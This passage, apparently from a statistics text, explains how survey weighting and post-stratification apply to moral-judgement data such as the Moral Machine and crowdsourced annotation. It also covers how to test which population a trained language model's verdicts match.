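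The post-stratification can't distinguish between these readings because it contains no answers from non-visitors. Awad and colleagues call it a "strong assumption" that participants in a cell resemble non-participants in that cell, and write that the analysis is not enough to establish what a representative sample would have shown. They are a little more confident in the main article, where they count the post-stratification among the good signs for the reliability of the data, but they also warn policymakers not to treat the data as the final word on what societies want.

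Some of their other checks have the same limitation. Visitors who took the survey made much the same choices as visitors in general, but both groups had chosen to come to the site. Countries culturally closer to the United States gave answers closer to the American ones, with a correlation of 0.49. This suggests that the answers reflect real differences between countries, but a bias shared by every country would not change the correlation.

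Samples recruited in other ways are more useful. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) gave simplified versions of the dilemmas to people on Prolific in the United States and Britain. They recruited participants to roughly match the population on age, gender and ethnicity. Among the 1,129 people who had to choose one group or the other, the results were in the same direction as the Moral Machine's. These participants had signed up for paid studies in general, so an interest in driverless cars is unlikely to explain the agreement.

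A Swedish survey supports two of the preferences. In *Should it stay, or swerve?* (2024), Habla, Kataria and colleagues asked a sample of 1,317 members of a university's survey panel, stratified by sex, age and education, whether a car should hit a fallen rock and kill its passengers or swerve and kill pedestrians. Respondents spared the pedestrians in 78% of choices. This fell to 61% when the pedestrians were crossing on a red light and rose to 89% when they were children. Habla and colleagues assigned people to these versions at random, so the differences show that lawfulness and age matter to Swedes too.

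So the first reading is probably right about the direction of most of the preferences, at least in these countries, but it has much less support on their strength. In Bigman and Gray's forced choice, 87.7% saved women over men, a gap of about 75 points. That is wider than the Moral Machine's 49-point gap for age, although gender was one of the site's weaker preferences. Part of the reason may be that Bigman and Gray asked about gender by itself, whereas a Moral Machine dilemma also varies other features that can outweigh a slight preference for women.

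Sweden's 78% for sparing pedestrians likewise looks much stronger than the Moral Machine's weak preference for sparing them, the only preference that weighting changed noticeably in the American data. But in the Swedish survey, sparing the pedestrians also meant not swerving, so the figure combines two preferences that the Moral Machine separates.

The weights also left out religion and politics. Awad and colleagues' survey asked about both, but the census file has no matching figures. If American visitors are one standard deviation less religious than other people in the same cell, then going by the table above, they would spare humans over pets 9 points less often, which is five times the correction for gender. The actual difference in religiosity is unknown, but survey takers in the trolley-problem mode averaged only 25 on a scale from 0 (not religious) to 100 (religious).

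### Three ways to weight countries

Awad and colleagues post-stratified only one country. Repeating the analysis for the other 129 countries that had at least 100 respondents would have required comparable census data for each of them. Even then, they would have had to decide how much each country should count in the global result. They describe three options:

- **Leave the proportions as they are.** The sample then stands for a "population of interest", people who use the internet and care about driverless cars. This means accepting that such people really are 28% female and come from each country in the proportions that visited the site, which is hard to check.
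- **Count every country equally.** Luxembourg would then matter as much as India. The 130 countries had between 101 and 448,125 respondents, so one person in the smallest sample would count for about 4,400 people in the largest.
- **Weight countries by population.** China and India would then have a large influence on the result, which some people would also object to.

Reweighting countries also requires assuming that, for example, Indians who took the test resemble Indians who didn't. Awad and colleagues conclude that all three options are justifiable and open to criticism, and they use the first in the main article.

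The choice matters because countries differ more than the American cells did. The preference for sparing the young, for example, is much weaker in a cluster of mostly Asian and Islamic countries. Suppose there were only two countries, one with 90% of the visitors but 20% of the people. If the gap in favour of the young were 50 points in that country and 30 in the other, the global figure would be 48 points unweighted, 40 with countries weighted equally and 34 with countries weighted by population. Even with perfect census data, we couldn't tell which of these is the right "global" preference.

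Other researchers have also used the Moral Machine data without weighting it to match the world's population. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) used 18.25 million comparisons from the site to build a program that chooses by simulated vote. To estimate the electorate's views, its designers drew voters at random from the site's visitors, so a country's influence depended on how many of its people had visited. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) scores language models by their distance from the experiment's aggregate human preferences. A model could therefore score better by becoming more like the site's visitors, even if this made it less like the world's population.

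### When the question itself shapes the answer

Bigman and Gray mainly objected to the Moral Machine's question, which makes people choose who dies and so doesn't let them answer that the car should ignore age or gender. In their first study, they randomly assigned 2,352 people to one of two versions of the question. One forced a choice between two groups, and the other added a third option, to treat the lives of both groups equally.

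When the equal option was available, 97.9% of participants chose it between men and women, and about 80% chose it between children and elderly people. The equal option was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more lives or fewer. In another study, 89.9% of participants preferred a car that considers only features of the situation, such as the number of lives, over one that also considers personal features such as age and status.

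Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), answered that this wording is itself biased, because the first two options mention killing and the third doesn't. They suggest that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would describe the third option just as accurately and attract fewer people. Bigman and Gray had already tried a less flattering version, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Awad and colleagues note that support for equality then fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. It was still 92.6% for gender and 84.7% for status.

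The reply also presents new data from 585,531 visitors to the Moral Machine site, who used sliders to state how much each feature should matter. The midpoint of a slider meant treating both sides equally.

| Feature | Moral Machine dilemmas | Most common slider answer | Bigman and Gray, with an equal option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of lives | Spare more | Spare more | Spare more |
| Age | Spare the young | Spare the young | Treat equally |
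| Lawfulness | Spare the lawful | Spare the lawful | Treat equally; with the less flattering wording, 53.1% would spare the lawful |
| Social status | Spare higher status | Treat equally | Treat equally |
| Gender | Spare women (weak) | Treat equally | Treat equally |
| Fitness | Spare the fit (weak) | Treat equally | Treat equally |

The two sides therefore agree on more than the exchange suggests, and their clearest remaining conflict is over age. The sliders don't settle it because each one started at the preference estimated from the dilemmas the visitor had just answered, and this starting point may have kept some answers close to the forced choices.

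Awad and colleagues also argue that visitors who wanted the car to ignore age could have ignored it themselves, and that if millions had done so, the preference for the young would have disappeared. But it would have disappeared only if nearly all visitors had ignored age. If 51% of visitors ignored age and the other 49% always spared the young, the younger group would survive in 25.5% + 49% = 74.5% of dilemmas, which is the actual result.

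People who favour equality may still favour one group when they have to choose. Bigman and Gray randomly split the same samples into two groups, so the groups should have had similar views. If 87.7% of people save women when forced to choose and 97.9% prefer equality when they can, then at least 85.6% would do both. For most people, the forced answer only breaks a tie, and they wouldn't want it as a rule for cars.

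Weights can't correct for this, because they change how much each person's answer counts, not which answers the person could give. In the Moral Machine dilemmas, the share answering "treat them equally" is 0% in all 280 cells, so the weighted average is 0% for any target population. Weighting Bigman and Gray's two groups to the same census figures wouldn't remove the difference between them either, since random assignment had already given them a similar make-up. To find out how many people want a car to ignore age, researchers have to offer that answer. They can test the effect of its wording by giving different versions to random parts of the sample.

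## Testing whom a trained model matches

Weights can also help an analyst examine a model trained on people's answers. An analyst who has the training labels can retrain the model on weighted labels to measure how the make-up of the annotator pool affected it. With only the finished model, the analyst can check whether its verdicts are closer to the raw label means or to the post-stratified ones, which shows whom the model resembles, whatever the reason.

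### Retraining on weighted labels

In the retraining test, the analyst trains two copies of a model, one on raw labels and the other on weighted labels, with the same starting point, settings and training items. The analyst then compares their outputs on acts that neither copy has seen. If both copies had learned perfectly, then for an act like skipping the cousin's wedding, the raw-label copy would predict that 38% of people call it wrong, and the weighted-label copy would predict 50%.

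Training involves chance, for example in the order of the training examples, so the analyst has to train each version several times with different random seeds. A third version, trained with the same weights shuffled randomly among the annotators, is a useful control because it shows how much uneven weighting changes the outputs regardless of who receives the extra weight.

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, apply the weights by copying labels. PAIR stands for Population-Aligned Instance Replication. It starts from the ordinary post-stratification weight (share of the population ÷ share of the pool) and then takes two steps:

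scaled weight = weight × *K*

extra copies of each label = round(scaled weight) − 1

*K* can be any convenient constant, because only the ratios between weights matter. In Eckman and colleagues' example, half the population is type A and half is type B, but each item has six labels from type A and three from type B. The weights are 0.5 ÷ ⅔ = 0.75 for type A and 0.5 ÷ ⅓ = 1.5 for type B. Multiplying by *K* = 4/3 turns them into 1 and 2, so each type B label gets one extra copy and the type A labels stay as they are.

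In the wedding example, multiplying the weights of 0.625 and 2.5 by *K* = 1.6 gives 1 and 4. Adding three copies of each of the 20 older annotators' labels brings the total to 160 labels. Of these, 24 + 56 = 80 are "wrong" labels, which is the same 50% as before.

The scaling factor *K* matters when weights are not whole numbers. Raking by age and education gave weights of 0.46, 0.90, 1.70 and 3.30. Without scaling, 0.46 rounds to zero and the formula removes all 50 younger graduates. With *K* = 2.2, the four groups' labels appear 1, 2, 4 and 7 times, and every group is within about 1.2 percentage points of its raked share.

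Copying labels adds no information, so the wedding's effective sample size is still 64 even though it now has 160 labels. Software that treats the copies as separate people will underestimate the uncertainty. Eckman and colleagues mention that developers could instead apply the weights during training, by multiplying each label's contribution to the model's error by its weight. This has much the same effect and avoids the rounding.

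### The PAIR simulation

Eckman and colleagues tested PAIR on real tweets with partly simulated annotators. They started with 3,000 English tweets, each judged by 15 people for offensive language and for hate speech, and randomly drew 12 of the judgements for each tweet. Then they imagined a population split equally between two types of people. If a share *p* of the 12 real annotators called a tweet offensive, a type A person would do so with probability *p* − β and a type B person with probability *p* + β, with both probabilities kept between 0 and 1. The bias, β, ranged from 5 to 30 percentage points.

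For each level of bias, they made four versions of the data:

| Data set | Type A labels per tweet | Type B labels per tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Unbalanced, 9 labels | 6 | 3 |
| Unbalanced, 12 labels | 9 | 3 |
| Adjusted with PAIR | 6 | 3, plus a copy of each |

They trained RoBERTa on 2,000 of the tweets and tested it on 500 others. RoBERTa is a language model from 2019 that researchers often use to classify text. Each result is an average over five random seeds.

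They measure calibration as the gap between the model's average predicted probability and the average share of annotators who called a tweet offensive. Apart from tweets that hit the limits at 0 and 1, the labels in the two unbalanced data sets are too low by an average of β ÷ 3 and β ÷ 2, which is 10 and 15 points when the bias β is 30 points.

Weighting worked for offensive language. The calibration error of models trained on the unbalanced data grew with the bias, while the error of the adjusted models stayed close to that of the representative ones. Accuracy, which Eckman and colleagues measured with the F1 score, hardly differed between the four data sets. This is expected, because a shift of 10 points changes a yes-or-no prediction only for tweets already close to the threshold. A developer who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the annotators' make-up made no difference.

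For hate speech, which was much rarer, PAIR brought no clear improvement, and the representative models had the worst calibration over much of the range of bias. Eckman and colleagues attribute this to the small number of positive labels and the design of the simulation. The fact that the simulated share of positive labels cannot fall below zero probably plays a large part. If none of the 12 real annotators called a tweet hateful and the bias is 20 points, type A people never call it hateful, but type B people do so 20% of the time. The representative data then average 10%, and the two unbalanced data sets average 6.7% and 5%. The calibration measure compares predictions with the original share, which is 0%, so the unbalanced data look better. When Eckman and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the tweets on which the real annotators had split between 40:60 and 60:40, far from both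 0% and 100%, PAIR improved calibration for both kinds of label. That analysis used just 267 tweets for offensive language and 360 for hate speech.

The calibration result is also based on the average over all tweets, where errors in opposite directions cancel. The average error per tweet, reported in an appendix, grew with the bias and followed the pattern of the accuracy scores. So there is little sign that weighting improved predictions for individual tweets, and individual predictions matter most for a model that gives verdicts on particular acts.

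The simulation was also a favourable case for weighting. It assumed that annotators of each type judge exactly as other people of that type do, which rules out within-stratum selection, and that analysts know everyone's type. Real analysts have to rely on characteristics such as age and education, which may predict poorly who is strict and who is lenient. The labels were also about offensive and hateful language, not about whether an act is wrong.

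### Retraining with real raters

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to each rate five chatbot responses for qualities including toxicity and emotional awareness. They then trained separate copies of seven language models on ratings from different groups of raters and used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to score the copies' output.

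Copies trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 percentage points lower for toxicity than copies trained on men's. Copies trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher for emotional awareness than copies trained on conservatives', and copies trained on White raters' feedback differed by 4.6 points from copies trained on Black raters'.

These experiments replace one group completely with another, whereas weighting only changes the proportions. If the effect varies linearly with the mix, raising women's share of the ratings from 40% to 50% would lower toxicity by about 0.35 points. The p-value of 0.002 for the full difference implies a standard error of about 1.1 points, so an experiment of this size could not detect a change that small. A retraining test with realistic weights would need many more training runs, or groups that disagree much more.

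Ali and colleagues also compared ways of combining the ratings. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on their scale, and training on the majority's view reduced it by 0.158. Keeping every rating gives about three times as many examples, which could explain part of the difference. But training on each response's average rating, which also leaves one example per response, reduced toxicity by 0.229, so majority voting itself seems to discard something useful. A retraining test on majority labels could likewise miss a real effect, because weights change a majority label only when they move an item across the 50% line.

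The copies also need a suitable test. In *Survey-aware Machine Learning* (2026), Oh, Zheng and colleagues trained two models to predict diabetes from a US health survey that deliberately oversamples older people. Only one model used the survey weights. The researchers scored each model by how often it gave a person with diabetes a higher predicted risk than a person without it.

| | Unweighted test | Weighted test |
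|---|---|---|
| Trained without weights | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Trained with weights | 0.782 | 0.830 |

The two models look identical on the unweighted test. The model trained with weights scores better on the weighted test, although the confidence intervals overlap. An analyst who retrained a moral model on weighted labels but scored it against raw ones could likewise find no benefit, or even a loss, because raw labels reflect the annotator pool.

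### Comparing a finished model with two averages

Few people outside the companies that develop commercial language models have the data to retrain them, but an analyst can still compare a finished model's outputs with the two averages. The regression below illustrates how to do this, but it is not an established procedure.

For each act that the model did not meet in training, let *r* be the raw label mean, *w* the post-stratified mean and *m* the model's own figure. For a model that returns probabilities, *m* is the probability of "wrong". For a chatbot, it can be the share of repeated runs in which the answer is "wrong". The analyst then fits a line across all the acts:

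*m* − *r* = *a* + *b* × (*w* − *r*)

The slope *b* measures how far the model's judgements differ from the annotator pool's where the weighted judgements also differ. A slope near 0 means the model matches the pool, and a slope near 1 means it matches the weighted population. The intercept *a* captures any general tendency of the model to be harsher or more lenient than the pool.

If a model puts the share who call skipping the wedding wrong at 41%, it has moved 3 of the 12 points from *r* to *w*, a ratio of 0.25. Here are invented outputs for two more of the earlier examples:

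| Act | *r* | *w* | *m* | *w* − *r* | *m* − *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping the wedding | 38% | 50% | 41% | +12 | +3 |
| Reading a partner's messages | 48% | 45% | 47% | −3 | −1 |
| Hurting an animal for fun | 98.2% | 98.5% | 99% | +0.3 | +0.8 |

The best-fitting line through these three acts also has a slope of 0.25, though a real test would need far more of them.

With two strata, the slope measures how far the age mix implied by the model's answer lies from the pool's mix towards the population's. A mixture of 72.5% younger and 27.5% older people would produce the 41%, and 27.5% is a quarter of the way from older people's share of the pool (20%) to their share of the population (50%). The slope can also be below 0 or above 1. A model that answered just as the younger annotators do would return 30%, which gives a slope of −0.67. Galarnyk and colleagues found that most language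 models come closest to the youngest annotators, which suggests that negative slopes could be common where age is the main imbalance.

### How the slope can mislead

The raw mean *r* appears on both sides of the equation, so a chance error in it moves both sides together. Suppose that 30% of younger and 70% of older people condemn each of two acts, and that a model exactly matches the usual pool of 80% younger and 20% older annotators, returning 38% for both acts. By chance, 30 of the 100 annotators for one act are older, but 10 of the 100 for the other. The raw means are then 42% and 34%, while the weighted mean *w* is 50% for both.

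| | *w* − *r* | *m* − *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Act with 30 older annotators | +8 | −4 |
| Act with 10 older annotators | +16 | +4 |

Both columns rise by 8 points, so the slope is 1. A model that perfectly matches the pool would therefore pass the test as a perfect match with the population.

To fix this, the analyst splits each act's annotators at random into two halves, A and B, and calculates *w* − *r* from half A and *m* − *r* from half B, so that chance variation in one half can't affect both differences.

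Splitting leaves another problem, because noise in *w* − *r* pulls the slope towards zero. Suppose that each half has 20 younger and 5 older annotators, that each age group divides 70:30 one way or the other, and that the true effect of weighting varies between acts with a standard deviation of 6 points. The noise in *w* − *r* then has a standard deviation of about 7 points, and a model that matched the weighted population perfectly would get a slope of only 0.43. To correct for this, the analyst can use both halves again:

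*b* = covariance of (*w* − *r* in half A) with (*m* − *r* in half B) ÷ covariance of (*w* − *r* in half A) with (*w* − *r* in half B)

The noise in the two halves is independent, so on average it drops out of both covariances. Averaging over many random splits makes the result steadier. If the same people labelled many acts, the analyst should also keep all of each person's labels in the same half of each split, because a harsh annotator who appeared in both halves would make their noise correlated.

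**Too little difference between *w* and *r*.** If weighting hardly changes the labels, no model can be much closer to one average than to the other. Suppose a model's figures differ from the human averages by about 10 points for reasons unrelated to weighting. If the effect of weighting varies between acts by 6 points, the test needs about 45 acts to estimate the slope with a standard error of 0.25. If it varies by 1 point, the test needs about 1,600 acts, before allowing for noise in the labels. Choosing acts on which groups disagree makes the test much stronger, but the analyst should choose them using answers from annotators who are not counted in *w* or *r*. Otherwise the selection will favour acts where *w* and *r* differ by chance.

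A large difference between groups doesn't help if it is the same for every act. If older people were 40 points harsher about everything, *w* − *r* would be 12 points for every act, and it would be impossible to estimate the slope of a line with an intercept. Dropping the intercept makes the calculation possible, but then a model that is 12 points too harsh for any other reason will appear to match the population.

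If 38% of the pool and 48% of the weighted population condemn an act, the majority label is "not wrong" in both cases, so comparing majority labels misses the 10-point difference. Models can also give more extreme answers than the people they learned from. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, cites work by Takemoto in which larger language models broadly shared the aggregate preferences from the Moral Machine but expressed them almost deterministically.

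Exaggeration distorts the slope. A model that has learned only from the pool but doubles every distance from 50% would return 26% for the wedding instead of 38%, giving a ratio of −12 ÷ 12 = −1. For an act with a raw mean of 60% and a post-stratified mean of 70%, it would return 70%, giving a ratio of 1. Adding *r* to the regression as a second predictor can separate exaggeration from the effect of weighting, as long as each act has enough annotators to measure *r* well.

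### Why a match does not show its cause

The model may have learned the wider population's views during pretraining, before any training on moral labels, so a slope of 0.25 doesn't mean that a quarter of its moral training came from that population.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, show how lasting such influences can be. A reward model scores possible answers, and developers use the scores to steer a language model towards what human raters prefer. Christian and colleagues trained reward models starting from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, using the same comparisons and settings for both. They then had the models score every word in the vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

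Reward models based on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and those based on Gemma to words about love and relationships. The original language models differed in the same way. In one experiment with about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed much the same. In another, the gap had largely closed after about 100,000 comparisons, but both models still differed from a third, Qwen. Because the starting model made a difference, the raters can't have been the only source of the reward models' values.

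An analyst can partly separate the two sources by running the regression before and after training the model on the moral labels. If the slope was already 0.25 beforehand, the labels didn't produce it. The retraining test separates the sources more clearly because both copies have the same pretraining.

A model may also match a survey because it can predict the results. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, Doudkin (2026) had language models answer survey questions in the role of up to 500 people, each described by four demographic traits. He also asked the same models directly what share of the population would choose each option. The direct estimates missed the published results by 6.3 points on average, compared with 12.4 for the simulated people, and were closer in all nine comparisons.

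An analyst needs to distinguish asking a model for its own verdict ("Is it wrong to skip the wedding?") from asking it to forecast public opinion ("How many people would call it wrong?"), because a model could forecast the public's view accurately and still give a different verdict. Survey items with no published results are also safer, since the model's training data can't include the answers.

Some researchers test whether demographics explain a mismatch by giving the model a persona to answer as. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), which compares people's and models' judgements of moral dilemmas, estimated the human judges' ages and genders and gave the models personas with a similar mix. If such personas don't close the gap, demographics may be irrelevant, or the model may not be responding to the personas. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language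 models* (2026) reports that varying the personas' age, gender and student status changed models' answers only weakly.

In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024) compared demographic personas with placebo personas, a useful control that gave irrelevant details such as a zodiac sign or house number. Unlike some earlier researchers, they found notable effects of gender, race and age on ratings of offensiveness and politeness.

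A model may closely match people's verdicts without matching the thinking behind them. In the 2026 study of motives, five language models responded to a whistleblowing scenario. Their moral judgements were closer to people's than their views of the whistleblower's motives were.

### Why a probability sample is a better reference

The regression uses *w* to represent the population's view, but *w* comes from the same annotators as *r*. If annotators judge differently from other people of their age, sex and education, that difference biases both averages.

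In one of the earlier versions of the wedding example, the annotators were harsher than their peers in both age groups, and the true population mean was 35%. A model that returned 35% would match the public exactly. But 35% is 3 points below *r*, while *w* is 12 points above *r*, so the ratio is −0.25. The test would place this model further from the population than the annotator pool is.

A probability sample avoids this problem because its members did not choose to become annotators. With 1,000 respondents from a simple random sample, the standard error of a percentage is at most 1.6 points. Many of the people selected will refuse to take part, so the sample still needs weights, and those who accept may differ from those who refuse. But this error has a different source from the error in the labels, and the analyst no longer has to assume that crowdworkers judge the way other people do.

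Such a sample also lets the analyst compare all three figures directly, to see how close the model is to the public and whether weighting improved the labels. If the population mean for the wedding is estimated at 47.5%, the model's 41% is 6.5 points away, closer than the raw mean but further than the post-stratified mean. Collecting such a sample for every item in a large data set would be too expensive, but a few hundred randomly chosen items would be enough to estimate typical distances.

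Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, point out that any human reference is an uncertain estimate. They also give an example of how an average can hide errors. One group chooses an option 80% of the time, and an equally large group chooses it 20% of the time. A model answering on behalf of each group chooses it 20% of the time for the first and 80% for the second. The model's overall average of 50% is correct, but it is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

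### Comparisons of models with surveyed groups

Researchers have mostly compared models with separate demographic groups instead of with a weighted average, a pattern set by two projects from 2023. Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, whose members Pew recruits by random sampling. Elle (2025) reports in *Reward Model Perspectives* that OpinionQA covers 493 questions and 60 demographic groups. Santy, Liang and colleagues used the NLPositionality ratings to compare data sets and models, including Delphi, with different groups of volunteers. They found that the data sets and models were closest to Western, White, college-educated and younger people.

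Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, summarise the work on OpinionQA and similar tests as showing that language models mirror certain groups of Americans, such as the wealthy and educated. Their own results show why a ranking of groups needs a scale. They measured the distance between groups' answers and the answers of models that had instructions to respond as a member of the group:

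| Answers compared with those of 22 groups | Average distance on OpinionQA |
|---|---|
| Another sample of people from the same group | 0.031 |
| Llama 3 70B after training on other survey results | 0.094 |
| Llama 3 70B with the best simple prompt | 0.138 |
| Equal shares for every answer | 0.178 |

In 6 of the 16 combinations of model and prompting method, the models were further from people than a guess that gave every answer an equal share. The group closest to a model can therefore still be far from it. Training on survey results closed about 41% of the gap between the prompted Llama model and the human limit. Suh and colleagues trained on each group's distribution of answers, which pollsters had already weighted. Using these distributions serves the same purpose as PAIR's copies but needs no individual labels.

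Elle compared seven reward models with the groups in OpinionQA. The ranking of groups by closeness was fairly similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, and was especially consistent for income (0.91). The reward models came closest to people from the American South with less formal education, which is almost the opposite of the usual finding for language models. The method may contribute to this, because Elle turned reward scores into shares of opinion with a formula that gives nearly equal shares when the scores are close together. Groups whose members disagree a lot could come out closer for that reason alone.

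More recent models don't give a uniform picture either. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 500 people on Prolific and 26 language models about 25 quantities that a court might have to judge, such as how long a traffic stop should last. About half of the people gave a reasonable amount, as the models did, and the rest gave an ideal one. The models' answers mostly fell within the human range, but some of the medians were far apart:

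| Reasonable amount | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Ban on working for a competitor | 6 months | 12 months |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |

Across all the questions, the models' answers were closer to those of men, White people, people aged 45 or over and people with a degree. The lean towards older people is small and conflicts with Galarnyk and colleagues' results for social norms. Patel and colleagues call for more research to confirm it. Their significance tests compare thousands of simulated pairs of people and models, so the p-values depend partly on how many pairs they chose to draw. For immigrant detention, the 80-day gap between people and models matters far more than which group is slightly closer to the models.

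The closest group can also vary between language models, as *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) found when it compared models with the ten largest combinations of gender, age and world region in a data set of annotators. Sample sizes can affect the comparison too. Schäfer and colleagues cite a study by Sun and colleagues in which most models agreed more with White raters than with Black or Asian ones. Where White raters are more numerous, as in POPQUORN, their average rating is less noisy, which could explain some of the higher agreement. Drawing the same number of raters from each group would remove this advantage.

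Studies of moral judgement agree more about the direction of the difference. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' ratings of short descriptions of moral violations with average human ratings from 2015. The models ranked the types of violation in roughly the same order as people did, but judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently.

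*Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) compared models with international surveys, which aim to represent whole countries and so are closer to the right reference than crowdworkers are. The models rated most topics as more acceptable than the survey respondents did, and their ratings varied less between countries. Multilingual models showed no convincing advantage over models trained on a single language.

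## When an annotator sample is too unrepresentative to correct

Weighting can correct some very lopsided samples. Before the 2012 US presidential election, researchers polled users of Microsoft's Xbox games console. Mercer (2017) reports in *Selection bias and models in nonprobability sampling* that 93% of the respondents were male and only 1% were 65 or older. After MRP, the poll came closer to the national vote than Pollster.com's polling average. But weighting can also increase errors, as it did for 12 of 17 online samples in a 2013 comparison that Mercer cites.

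Mercer, Kreuter and colleagues (2017), in *Theory and practice in non-probability surveys*, trace selection bias to three elements. They take the idea from research on cause and effect, where scientists often have to learn from groups that nobody assigned at random. Weighting gives the right answer if three conditions hold:

- *Exchangeability*: the researchers have measured every characteristic that affects both who takes part and how people answer, so that annotators in a stratum judge as other people in it would.
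- *Positivity*: no kind of person with distinctive answers is systematically missing.
- *Composition*: after weighting, the characteristics that matter occur in the same proportions in the sample as in the population.

Random selection with full response meets all three on average, even if nobody knows which characteristics matter. An opt-in sample has no such guarantee.

The Xbox poll met every condition unusually well. Only about 1% of its 345,000 respondents were older people, but that was still about 3,400 people. The researchers knew each respondent's party, which is an excellent predictor of votes, and they took the population figures for party from a 2008 exit poll. Moral data sets rarely have these advantages. One percent of Social Chemistry's 137 workers is about one person, and no census records anything that predicts moral verdicts as well as party predicts votes.

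### Wrong proportions after weighting

Composition is the easiest condition to check. It can fail even after raking, because raking matches each characteristic separately and can leave errors in the combinations. The analyst can find these errors by tabulating pairs of characteristics after weighting and comparing the tables with a census.

Pew Research Center's *Comparing MRP to raking for online opt-in polls* describes an opt-in sample that overrepresented registered voters by 17 percentage points overall and by 36 points among Hispanic adults. After raking, the Hispanic figure was still 14 points too high. MRP avoided this error because it weights every combination of characteristics by its population share, and its estimate of Hispanic turnout in 2012 had 12 points less bias than raking's.

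For US adults as a whole, however, the two methods reduced bias equally well. Raking did better for white adults and for people with no more than a high-school education. Errors in the combinations therefore matter most when an analyst wants separate estimates for groups, for example to find verdicts that all groups share.

### Strata with no annotators

Positivity fails when recruitment excludes a group of people. Crowdwork sites don't reach people who never go online, and a qualifying quiz in English can exclude recent immigrants. To detect the failure, the analyst counts the annotators in every stratum of the census table.

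Some strata will be empty by chance. A stratum with 2% of the population has a 45% chance (0.98⁴⁰) of being empty in a random sample of 40 people, but only a 2% chance in a random sample of 200. If a stratum of that size is empty in a pool of 200 annotators, something is probably keeping those people out, and recruiting more annotators in the same way may not help.

The analyst can calculate how much the missing people could matter. Let *e* be the share of the population in empty strata and *y* the post-stratified mean of the others. If everyone in the empty strata thinks the act is fine, the population mean is (1 − *e*) × *y*. If they all condemn it, the mean is higher by *e*. So if 20% of the population is in empty strata and the rest average 50%, the true figure lies between

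0.8 × 50% = 40% and 0.8 × 50% + 20% = 60%.

The width of this range always equals the share of the population that is missing. The Moral Machine's 20 empty cells held under 4% of the census population, so the range would be less than 4 percentage points wide. Crowdwork usually involves far fewer people. A pool of 40 raters can fill at most 40 of 300 cells, which would leave 87% of the population in empty cells if all cells were equally large. If the mean in the filled cells were 50%, the range would run from 7% to 93%.

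Real cells differ in size, and annotators are more likely to come from the large ones, so 40 raters would cover more of the population than that. But filling a fine grid still takes a large sample. With 300 equal cells, a random sample of 300 people would leave about 37% of the cells empty, and reducing this to 5% would take about 900 people.

An analyst can avoid empty strata by using fewer, broader ones, such as eight instead of 300. Forty raters could fill all eight, which makes positivity easier to meet. But exchangeability becomes harder to believe, because the analyst must assume that the missing people judge like the annotators in the same broad stratum.

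MRP also fills gaps by assumption. Suppose that the missing 20% are people over 65, and that three younger age groups of equal size condemn an act at rates of 40%, 50% and 60%, rising with age. A model that treats age groups as varying randomly around a common average would predict about 50% for the oldest group, while one that assumes a straight-line trend would predict 70%. The population estimates would be 50% and 54%, and nothing in the labels favours either model. Without a model, the data establish only that the population rate is between 40% and 60%.

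### Strata with very few annotators

Having one annotator in a stratum is little better than having none. If half of the population is 45 or older but only one annotator in a pool of 100 is, that annotator's weight is 50 and the effective sample size is about 4.

Weighting could correct such an imbalance in the Xbox poll because the poll was so large. If men and women are equally common in the population, weighting a sample that is 93% male reduces its effective size by about three quarters. The poll's 345,000 respondents would still have an effective sample size of about 90,000, but 137 annotators with the same imbalance would have one of 36.

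Effective sample size is calculated only from the weights, so a high value does not show that the labels are right. If recruiters use quotas to match the population on age, sex and education, every weight will be close to 1, and the effective size will be close to the actual size however unusual the annotators' opinions are.

### The data defect correlation

Exchangeability can fail for reasons that no demographic table records. Workers who find a topic upsetting may abandon the task, for instance, which would remove some of the people most likely to condemn the acts in it. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives a formula that shows how much damage this sort of selection can do:

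raw label mean − population mean = ρ × √((1 − *f*) ÷ *f*) × σ

Here *f* is the fraction of the population that took part, and σ is the standard deviation of answers across the whole population, including people who were never asked. The *data defect correlation*, ρ, is the correlation, across that population, between taking part and giving a particular answer. It is zero if people who condemn an act are as likely to take part as people who don't. The formula describes the same gap that the earlier chapter split into composition and within-stratum selection, and both are exact.

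Suppose that 100,000 people out of 250 million judge an act that half of the population condemns, and that ρ is 0.005. Then *f* is 0.0004, the square root is about 50, σ is 0.5, and the error is

0.005 × 50 × 0.5 = 0.125, or 12.5 percentage points.

A simple random sample of 16 people has a standard error of 12.5 points, so Meng's effective sample size for the 100,000 is about 16. Kish's effective sample size is a different measure, which covers only the loss from unequal weights. The usual formula would give a margin of error of ±0.3 points for the 100,000. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, because the larger a biased sample is, the more confident people become in a wrong estimate.

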